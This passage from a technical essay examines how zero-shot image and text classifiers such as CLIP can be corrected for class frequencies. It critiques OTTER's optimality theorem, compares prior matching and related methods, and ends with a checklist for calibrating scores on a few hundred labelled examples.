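Theorem 4.2 of Shin and colleagues states that OTTER reproduces the Bayes-optimal predictions if the model is calibrated on its source population, there are no ties, and the stated shares are the true ones. This claim is false when classes overlap. In the camera example with 1% rare pictures and a likelihood ratio of 19, a flagged picture has a 16% chance of showing the rare species, so the Bayes-optimal rule never predicts it. OTTER has to label 100 of the 10,000 pictures "rare". It would choose them from the 590 flagged pictures and be right about 16 times. It would then make about 168 errors, 84 false alarms and 84 missed rare pictures, compared with 100 errors from always answering "common".

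The problem doesn't depend on many pictures having identical scores, as they do in that example. In the version where scores follow bell curves, the Bayes-optimal rule labels a picture "rare" when the lead exceeds 4.60. This produces about 72 "rare" labels and 52 errors. To reach 100 "rare" labels, OTTER has to lower the threshold to about 3.64, which correctly labels 10 more rare pictures but adds 18 false alarms.

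The proof assumes that the stated shares equal the shares that the Bayes-optimal classifier *predicts*, a condition that the theorem leaves out. It first shows that the source and target posteriors differ only by constants for each class and each image, which don't affect the assignment. It then applies an earlier result, Theorem 4.1, to the Bayes-optimal classifier. Under that result, optimal transport returns a classifier's labels if the class totals equal the number of images to which the classifier already gives each label. The theorem is correct with the missing condition added. To meet that condition, the stated share of the rare species would have to be zero in the first camera example and about 0.7% in the second.

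Predicted and true shares nearly agree when the classes hardly overlap, or when two equally common classes have equal error rates. Otherwise, a user would need the Bayes-optimal predictions to calculate the predicted shares, and a user who already had those predictions would not need OTTER.

Shin and colleagues report that a simulation confirmed the theorem, though the difference in accuracy was small. The simulation used two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and one class made up 10% of the data. The Bayes-optimal rule predicts that class 6.2% of the time and has an accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 92.2% when predictions match the true shares.

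### Matching average probabilities

Prior matching avoids this problem. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, developed it for language models that classify a text by the probability of label words such as "good" and "bad". It multiplies each class's probability by a weight $\alpha_k$, rescales the results to sum to one, and chooses the weights so that

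$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha_k\, p_k(x_i)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, p_j(x_i)} = \hat\pi_k$$

Multiplying by $\alpha_k$ is the same as adding $\log \alpha_k$ to the score, so prior matching also finds one offset per class. But it matches average probabilities, and the true posteriors do average to the class frequencies over a large batch. If the scores are ideal apart from class offsets, prior matching therefore finds the correct solution, which removes those offsets and adds the log prior. In the first camera example, every picture gets the correct probability, so none is labeled "rare". The logit scale still has to be right, since probabilities with the correct average can be wrong for individual images.

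A softened version of OTTER links it to prior matching. This version adds the penalty $\varepsilon \sum T_{ij}\log T_{ij}$ to the total cost, which spreads each image's unit over several classes. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this by rescaling the rows and columns of T in turn. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations* (2026) proves that each row of such a solution is a softmax with a constant for each column. With ε = 1, the rows are the softmax of the original scores plus class offsets, which is exactly prior matching. As ε approaches zero, the solution approaches OTTER's. To get probabilities from the softened version, a user should fit the temperature first and then set ε to 1, because any other value rescales the scores.

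In the two-image example, prior matching gives label 1 a probability of 0.71 for the first image and 0.29 for the second. OTTER has no comparable output. The difference between its constants could be anything from 0.41 to 2.20, which would put the first image's probability of label 1 anywhere from 0.50 to 0.86.

Liusie and colleagues tested prior matching on FlanT5, a language model, with many combinations of prompts and label words, assuming that all classes were equally common. Average accuracy rose from 85.4% to 93.1% on film reviews from IMDB and from 45.2% to 78.5% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Using the true labels to choose the class weights gave 93.5% and 79.4%, so better weights could have added little accuracy.

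### How much OTTER gained

Shin and colleagues tested OTTER on 17 image datasets with CLIP ViT-B/16 and on four text datasets with BERT, an older language model. They gave OTTER the exact class frequencies of each test set. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points on images and 15.5 on text (15.9 in the abstract). According to the abstract, OTTER beat baselines such as prior matching on 17 of the 21 datasets, but in the main results it beat prior matching on all 21. The table shows a selection of the results.

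| Test set | Commonest class ÷ rarest | Zero-shot | Prior matching | OTTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 60.2% | 53.6% | 62.9% |
| Food101 | 1.00 | 85.6% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| EuroSAT | 1.67 | 32.9% | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| Caltech256 | 15.94 | 79.8% | 9.5% | 87.0% |
| Caltech101 | 49.06 | 79.8% | 59.3% | 88.7% |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 19.45 | 74.0% | 58.8% | 91.7% |
| CivilComments (text) | 8.26 | 48.4% | 57.2% | 81.4% |

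ImageNet and Food101 are exactly balanced, so the gains there must come from removing class offsets.

On two text datasets, Amazon reviews and CivilComments, OTTER is less accurate than always predicting the more common label. Each dataset has two labels, and based on the ratios in the table, that baseline would be right 95.1% of the time on Amazon reviews and 89.2% on CivilComments. OTTER's labels are still more useful than a constant answer, but matching the right label counts doesn't guarantee the highest accuracy.

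The low figures for prior matching probably reflect failed optimisation. Both methods search for one constant per class, so matching counts rather than averages can hardly explain a gap of 77 points on Caltech256. Shin and colleagues write that prior matching is equally effective when properly optimised, but depends heavily on the temperature and learning rate. They tuned these on ten labelled images per class, a balanced sample that does not resemble Caltech256. OTTER needs no such tuning, and it took 8 seconds on 40,000 ImageNet images, compared with 38 for prior matching.

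### Training an adapter towards the stated shares

An earlier method, CLIPPR, trains a small network, called an adapter, on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder (Kahana, Cohen and Hoshen, 2022, *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors*). One part of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapter's average prediction and the assumed label distribution. The other penalises departures from CLIP's original labels, because the adapter could otherwise match the distribution by assigning labels at random.

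Assuming equal label shares, CLIPPR raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 57.59% to 60.42% on ImageNet and from 85.17% to 89.74% on CIFAR-10. But when Shin and colleagues ran it with the same encoder, ImageNet accuracy fell from 55.6% to 32.6%. The training set-up may explain the difference. Kahana and colleagues had to pool 5,120 images for each update on ImageNet because a batch of 128 can't represent 1,000 classes. An adapter can change scores differently for each image, so the argument that OTTER and prior matching only add a constant to each class's score doesn't apply to it.

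### When the stated distribution is wrong

A method that matches the stated label shares exactly will mislabel some images if those shares are wrong. If the stated share of "wolf" is 5 percentage points too high, at least 5% of all images will be wrongly labeled "wolf". In general, the error rate is at least the total variation distance between the stated and true shares, which is half the sum of their absolute differences.

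Shin and colleagues derive a bound in the other direction. Let T be the assignment with correct shares and costs and $\hat T$ the one with errors in both, each scaled so that its entries add up to one. Then

$$\lVert T - \hat T\rVert^2 \le \kappa^2\left(\lVert \hat\pi - \pi\rVert^2 + \lVert [\Delta_C]_+\rVert^2 + G^2\right) - \lVert w - \hat w\rVert^2$$

where $[\Delta_C]_+$ contains the positive errors in the costs, G measures how far the solution with errors is from optimal for the original problem, and w and $\hat w$ are the two dual solutions. The constant κ depends only on the original problem, but it is hard to compute or even to bound. A user therefore can't turn this formula into an expected loss of accuracy. When Shin and colleagues deliberately misstated the shares, by up to 0.2 in total variation, accuracy generally fell in proportion to the error.

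Errors in the estimated shares can easily cancel the benefit. When the shares were estimated with the confusion-matrix method from ten labelled images per class, OTTER made zero-shot CLIP less accurate on 13 of the 17 image collections. On SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scene, the estimated shares were off by 0.50 on average, which alone limits accuracy to about 50%, and accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.6%. CLIPPR is also sensitive to a wrong prior. When Kahana and colleagues estimated people's ages from photographs, the average error was 7.99 years with CLIP and 5.73 years with CLIPPR and a good prior, but it rose to 9.25 years when the prior's average age was 45 instead of 33.

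Sometimes the experimenter knows the label distribution because they can set it. Language models often favour certain option letters in multiple-choice tests. Shin and colleagues shuffled the options so that each letter was equally likely to be correct, then used OTTER to make the model choose each letter equally often. Llama-2-7b's accuracy on science questions from ARC-Challenge rose from 36.0% to 45.5%.

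### Single images and small batches

OTTER's label for an image depends on the other images in the batch. In the two-image example, suppose the second image is replaced by one with a probability of 0.5 for each label. The labelling "2 and 1" now has a product of 0.30, while "1 and 2" has 0.20, so the first image's label changes from 1 to 2 although the image is the same. OTTER also assumes that the stated shares hold within each batch. If 1% of pictures show the rare species, OTTER must label one picture in every batch of 100 "rare", but 37% of random batches contain none.

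R-OTTER, a variant by Shin and colleagues, learns fixed class weights from OTTER's labels on a separate unlabelled batch and then classifies images one at a time. It raised accuracy on all nine image collections with 102 classes or fewer but lowered it on all eight with 196 or more, perhaps because each class had too few images for a reliable weight. Its average gain was 1.4 points, compared with 4.8 for OTTER.

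Another option is to update the offsets after each image. *Online Zero-Shot Classification with CLIP* (Qian and Hu, 2024) introduces OnZeta, a method for image streams that requires each class's average probability to reach a minimum share. OnZeta raises a class's offset when the class receives less than this minimum and lowers it, though never below zero, when the class receives more. With equal shares as the minimum, this step raised the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder from 60.32% to 61.96%. OnZeta stores no images, but each prediction still depends on the images that came before.

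### Successors to OTTER

GeoTTER, by Lee, Chakraborty and Lokhande (2026), adds information about which images resemble each other. It groups the embeddings into clusters and includes the distance between each cluster's centre and each class prompt in the transport cost. After solving the transport problem, it averages each image's assignment with those of its nearest neighbours. Across 17 image benchmarks, the median gain was 2.13% over OTTER and 6.82% over plain CLIP. The main version still needs the class frequencies, but the final labels may not match them exactly because of the averaging. Lee and colleagues found that softened OTTER consistently did better than the exact version.

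A small batch may contain only a few of the listed classes, so other recent work drops the stated distribution and estimates the shares within each batch. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) tested methods that refine all the predictions in a batch together. On uneven batches of 64 and 1,000 images, most of these methods did worse than plain CLIP. JPTA, the method in *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026), therefore varies how strictly the predictions must match the estimated shares. It uses Sinkhorn-style matching when similar images mostly get the same label and the predictions are clear, and a mild penalty otherwise. But its first estimate of the shares is the average of CLIP's predictions, so it can still mistake an over-scored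 class for a common one.

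## Conditions under which the corrections hold, and how to check them

The general correction subtracts each class's offset from its score, adds the log prior and applies the softmax. The result is the true posterior only if four conditions hold: the images in each class must look like that class's images in pretraining, each prompt must represent its class, each image must belong to exactly one listed class, and the scores must be close to their theoretical optimum. If a condition fails, the percentages still add up to 100 and may look reasonable, so the user has to check each condition separately.

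### A new camera or hospital

The log-prior correction requires p(x | k), the distribution of images in class k, for the target population, but the contrastive score describes that distribution in the pretraining data. Using the score therefore assumes label shift, meaning that the distribution of images within each class stays the same even if class frequencies change.

Suppose a hospital compares each chest X-ray with the prompts "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". One patient in ten has pneumonia, so the log prior odds are log(1/9) ≈ −2.20. The scores are ideal for the hospital's old X-ray machine, but a new machine produces softer images. This lowers the lead of "pneumonia", meaning its score minus the score for "no pneumonia", by 4 on every X-ray. An X-ray that would have had a lead of 3 now has a lead of −1.

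| | Log odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| New machine, no correction | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| New machine, log prior added | −3.20 | 0.04 |

Without the correction, the log odds are 1.8 too low, because the error from the missing prior and the error from the machine partly cancel. Adding the log prior removes only the first, which leaves an error of 4.

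The hospital may be able to notice this without labels. Under label shift, the scores within each class keep the same distribution, and only the proportions of the classes change. Suppose the leads on the old machine averaged 5.41 for patients with pneumonia and −5.41 for the others. Any mixture of these two groups has an average between −5.41 and 5.41, so an average of −8.3 over all patients on the new machine would mean that label shift does not hold.

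A new machine that raised every lead by 4 would be harder to detect. The average lead would be −0.3, which is also what the old machine would give if 47% of patients had pneumonia. But the histograms would differ. A real rise to 47% would produce two peaks of similar height, near −5.4 and 5.4, while the new machine would produce one main peak near −1.4.

If the X-rays are labelled, a more direct check is to compare the average lead within each class on the two machines. With 50 X-rays per class, the new averages have a standard error of about 0.47, so a change of 4 would be unmistakable and a change of 1 would be barely detectable. If every lead has changed by the same amount, a new class offset for the new machine corrects the error.

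Sometimes the evidence itself gets weaker. If the tumours in routine screening are smaller, the endoscopy detector from the first example might flag only 40% of the images with cancer instead of 80%, while still flagging 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio after a flag then drops from 8 to 4, and the probability of cancer drops from 7% to 4%. For an image without a flag, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.22 to 0.67. The old ratios are therefore too high for flagged images and too low for the others, so no single offset can correct both, and the user has to refit the scale as well.

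Estimates of class frequencies also become less accurate. If a new wildlife camera raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8% and the user still assumes 5%, the confusion-matrix method estimates that 4.3% of the pictures show the rare species, when the true share is 1%. It is safest to label some images from every camera or hospital and fit separate corrections for those that differ.

### From captions to classes

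The derivation treated a class and its prompt as the same event, but people describe pictures of dogs in thousands of ways. Let p(t | k) be the share of class k's images that have caption t. Then

$$\frac{p(x \mid k)}{p(x)} = \sum_t p(t \mid k)\,\frac{p(x \mid t)}{p(x)}$$

With ideal scores, the user would exponentiate each caption's score, average the results with weights p(t | k), take the logarithm and add log π.

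In an appendix, Li and colleagues define a class posterior using the framework for analysing zero-shot classification from *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They weight each caption by its overall frequency p(t) instead of p(t | k), which gives common classes a larger total weight, so the result is the posterior for the pretraining population. For any other population, the user has to divide each class's total by its pretraining frequency and multiply by π. The printed formula averages over the class's captions and also multiplies by p(t), which would count the frequency twice, and Bayes' rule requires a plain sum instead of the average.

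Li and colleagues also restate a result by Oko and colleagues that bounds the error of these probabilities. If the average log loss in the caption-matching task is ε above its minimum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the modelled class probabilities is at most ε on average. This follows because the class probabilities are sums of caption probabilities, and grouping outcomes can't increase the divergence between two distributions. The bound applies to the pretraining population and the full set of captions, but not to a softmax over one template per class.

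Software usually averages the templates' embeddings instead and rescales the result to length 1, as An and colleagues describe. The score is linear in the text embedding, so averaging the embeddings averages the scores. Because the scores are logarithms of density ratios, this gives the geometric mean of the ratios, but the formula above requires the arithmetic mean.

Suppose half of all dog captions are "a dog in the snow" and half are "a dog on a sofa". A snowy photograph has density ratios of 100 and 1 for the two captions. The mean of these ratios is 50.5, which gives a score of log 50.5 = 3.92. Averaging the two captions' scores instead gives 2.30, which makes the odds of "dog" five times too low. For a photograph that fits both captions equally well, the two methods agree. The error therefore varies between images, and a class offset can remove only its average.

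Rescaling the averaged embedding to unit length has the opposite effect. If two text embeddings have a cosine of 0.8, their average has a length of 0.95. Rescaling it raises a cosine of 0.28 with the image to 0.295, which adds 1.5 to the logit at a scale of 100. This hardly matters when all classes use the same templates, because they all gain about the same amount. But if one class has a single prompt and another has a varied set, the second gets an advantage on every image.

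*A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) derives a classifier that averages embeddings. In its theory, a weighted inner product of the two embeddings approximates the density ratio, so averaging the embeddings correctly averages the ratios. CLIP's loss fits the logarithm of the ratio instead, so this justification doesn't apply to CLIP.

### What captions leave out

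The class formula also assumes that the image and the class are independent once the caption is known. Without this assumption, p(x | t) could not replace the distribution of class k's images with caption t. To show what happens when the assumption fails, Mehta and Harchaoui compare the best prediction from the image itself with a prediction that goes through captions. They prove that the average squared difference is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first, residual dependence, measures how much information the image adds about the label once the caption is known. The second, prompt bias, measures how much the relationship between captions and labels implied by the prompts differs from the real one.

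Suppose 20% of the captions for dogs and cats say only "my new pet", and the rest name the animal. Dogs and cats are equally common, and every image clearly shows which animal it is. The residual dependence is 1 for the vague caption and 0 for the others, so the average is 0.2. A prediction through captions gives a clear picture of a dog only a 90% chance of being a dog, because it splits the 20% of vague captions evenly between the two animals.

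The bound also assumes that a given image has the same distribution of captions in use as in pretraining. Label shift violates this assumption. If corgis became as common as other dogs, the chance that the blurred photograph from the earlier example is captioned "corgi" would rise well above its original 5%. The bound therefore doesn't apply when a user needs a log-prior correction.

People also tend to leave obvious things out of captions. Suppose 30% of photographs show grass but only 1% of captions mention it, mostly in captions for pictures of lawns. Football photographs nearly always show grass, but only 0.5% of their captions mention it, so their density ratio for "grass" is 0.5. With the correct prior of 30%, a yes/no correction gives a football photograph only an 18% chance of showing grass, because the score measures whether people would write the word, not whether the object is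 there.

*Supervision Exists Everywhere* (2021) explains that templates such as "a photo of a {label}" are used because training texts are rarely a single word. Real captions can work much better than templates. Mehta and Harchaoui compared the two on three tasks, each with 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using captions from Flickr. Accuracy with captions overtook that of the 18 standard templates at about ten captions per class and levelled off at about 100. The largest gain was almost 15 percentage points, for a ResNet-50 model.

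They then had a language model, Llama 3, write the prompts. On DTD, top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the five highest-scoring) rose by nearly 20 points for two models. On Flowers102, the single template "a photo of a …, a type of flower" often did better than the generated prompts. They chose small models to leave room for improvement, and they measured only accuracy, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

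A user can check the prompts by rewording them and comparing the log loss on the same labelled images. The user can also split a class into recognisable kinds, such as dogs into huskies and poodles, and for each kind compare the average probability of "dog" with the share of correct labels. If huskies get too little probability, the user can add prompts for them and combine all the prompts with the exponentiated average.

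### Missing and overlapping classes

The denominator of Bayes' rule adds up π times the likelihood over all classes. This sum equals p(x) only if every image belongs to exactly one of those classes.

Suppose a picture from the wolf reserve shows a fox, but the user has listed only "dog" and "wolf", with priors of 1% and 99%. The picture scores 24 for "dog" and 22 for "wolf", but the priors bring the corrected probability of "wolf" to 93%. If the user adds "fox", with a score of 28 and a prior of 5%, and reduces the other priors in proportion, "fox" gets 95% and "wolf" 4%. Adding "fox" doesn't change the odds between "dog" and "wolf", so the first result holds only if the picture shows a dog or a wolf.

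A missing class also distorts estimates of class frequencies, because every method has to assign images of that class to one of the listed classes. If foxes are missing from the list but make up 10% of the pictures, and half of them look more like dogs than wolves, the estimated share of dogs can rise from 1% to about 6%, even if the classifier never confuses dogs with wolves.

Low scores for every prompt suggest that an image fits none of the labels, but this is only a rough check, because a trained score may contain a term that varies from image to image. Labelling a random sample by hand, with "none of these" as an option, is more reliable. If none of 300 sampled images gets that label, the true share of such images is probably below 1%. If some do, the user should add prompts for what those images show.

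Nested classes cause the opposite problem, because the denominator counts some images twice. Suppose 90% of pictures show wolves and 10% show dogs, and one dog in ten is a husky. The user lists "wolf", "dog" and "husky" with priors of 90%, 10% and 1%. A picture scores 27 for "wolf", 28 for "dog" and 30 for "husky".

| | Wolf | Dog | Husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in one softmax | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
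| Correct, with "dog" including huskies | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Adding the figures for "dog" and "husky" in the first row doesn't help, since it gives 0.34 instead of 0.23. The user should first compare "dog" with "wolf" and then ask which breed it is, or replace "dog" with a list of breeds that don't overlap. Nesting is usually visible in the list of labels. Labels overlap if an annotator could correctly give two of them to one image. If an image can show several different things at once, each label needs its own yes/no calculation.

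### How far trained scores fall short

All the corrections treat the score as a log density ratio, perhaps with the wrong scale and an offset for each class. Real models' scores can differ from this form in other ways.

Lin and Mei divide the shortfall of models trained on altered copies of the same picture into two parts. The generalisation error comes from having a finite number of training pairs and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The approximation error remains however much data there is, because the chosen family of networks can't represent the ideal score exactly.

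The length of the embeddings limits how well similarity scores can represent density ratios. If embeddings had only two numbers, 1,000 unrelated classes would have to share a circle, with neighbouring classes about 0.36 degrees apart. At a logit scale of 100, even a picture that matched its own class perfectly would score only 0.002 higher for that class than for the next one. CLIP's much longer embeddings have far more room, but they still can't reproduce every possible pattern of density ratios. In Mehta and Harchaoui's theory, too, the approximation becomes exact only as the embeddings become infinitely long.

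Training on a limited number of wrong candidates adds to the error. With batches of 32,768 pairs, a caption with a frequency of one in ten million appears about once in 300 batches, so training rarely corrects a score that is too high for it. For losses like CLIP's, Li and colleagues bound the gap between the training loss and the population loss. Their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + 1/√m, where n is the number of matching pairs and m the number of wrong candidates. It also contains a factor of exp(4B/τ), where B is the largest possible similarity and τ is the temperature. For cosine similarity B is 1, so at a temperature of 0.01 the factor is e⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁴. The bound therefore shows how the error depends on the amount of data but not how large the error is, and Li and colleagues say they did not aim for tight constants.

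Filtering the training data can change even the ideal score. The effect depends on what the filter looks at:

- A filter that looks only at captions, such as a cap on the number of pairs per search term, does no harm in theory, because it changes how common each caption is but not which images go with it.
- A filter that looks only at images creates class offsets. Suppose 60% of wolf pictures and 10% of dog pictures are blurred, and the filter removes 90% of blurred pictures. It keeps 46% of the wolves and 91% of the dogs. Each remaining wolf picture then makes up a larger share of its class, and the odds of "wolf" double on every image.
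- A filter that looks at how well the image and the caption match can change the scores differently for each image, so a constant can't undo it.

Labelled images help to tell these errors apart. For two classes, a and b, the user can fit a logistic regression to the lead of a over b:

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = c_0 + c_1\left(s(x,t_a) - s(x,t_b)\right)$$

With ideal scores, the slope c₁ is 1 and the intercept c₀ is the log ratio of the two classes' frequencies in the sample. If c₁ is below 1, the scores are too sharp, and a temperature of 1/c₁ corrects them. If c₀ differs from that log ratio, the scores contain a class offset. If a curve fits clearly better than a straight line, or the line differs between groups of images, a temperature and a set of constants aren't enough, and the user needs better prompts or a model trained on labelled images.

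### A checklist for a few hundred labelled cases

The same idea extends to more than two classes. As before, ρ stands for the class frequencies in the labelled sample, and $y_i$ is the true class of image i. The user chooses the temperature T and the offsets β that minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp\left(s(x_i,t_{y_i})/T - \beta_{y_i} + \log \rho_{y_i}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(s(x_i,t_j)/T - \beta_j + \log \rho_j\right)} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \beta_k^2$$

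The last term shrinks the offsets towards zero. Without it, a class with three labelled images could get an extreme offset by chance. Setting λ to 4 assumes that offsets are typically about half a unit. The amount of shrinkage for class k depends roughly on the sum of $p_k(1-p_k)$ over the labelled images, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class k. With λ = 4, the offset moves only a third of the way to its unshrunk value if the sum is 2, and about 90% of the way if it is 40.

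1. Label a random sample from the target population, with "none of these" and "more than one" as options. If annotators choose either option often, change the list of classes before fitting anything.
2. If an important class is rare, choose more of the images that the model flags. For the wildlife camera, the user could label 150 of the 590 flagged pictures and 150 of the other 9,410. Each labelled picture then represents about 4 pictures in the first group and 63 in the second, and the user should weight it accordingly in every log loss. With these weights, the formula needs log π instead of log ρ.
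3. Divide the labelled images into five parts. Fit on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Keep all images of the same patient or animal in the same part, or the results will look too good.
4. Compute the held-out log loss of three baselines: the plain softmax, the softmax with log π added, and a program that ignores the image and always states the class frequencies.
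5. Fit the temperature alone, with all offsets at zero.
6. Fit the temperature and the offsets together. Try several values of λ, and choose between them using only the four parts on which the model is fitted.
7. Compare the methods image by image on the held-out parts. Suppose the offsets lower the log loss by 0.03 on average over 300 images, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is about 0.017, so the gain is less than two standard errors, and the user should keep the simpler correction for now. If no correction beats the plain softmax, leave the scores alone.
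8. For the chosen method, compare the average probability of each class with its true share, separately for each camera, hospital or time of day. Large differences between groups suggest that label shift doesn't hold.
9. Refit the chosen correction on all the labelled images and store T, β and π separately. Within one population, only the difference between log π and β matters, so the fitted offsets can absorb much of an error in π. That error comes back when the class frequencies change and the user replaces π. A new camera, model or set of prompts calls for new labels.
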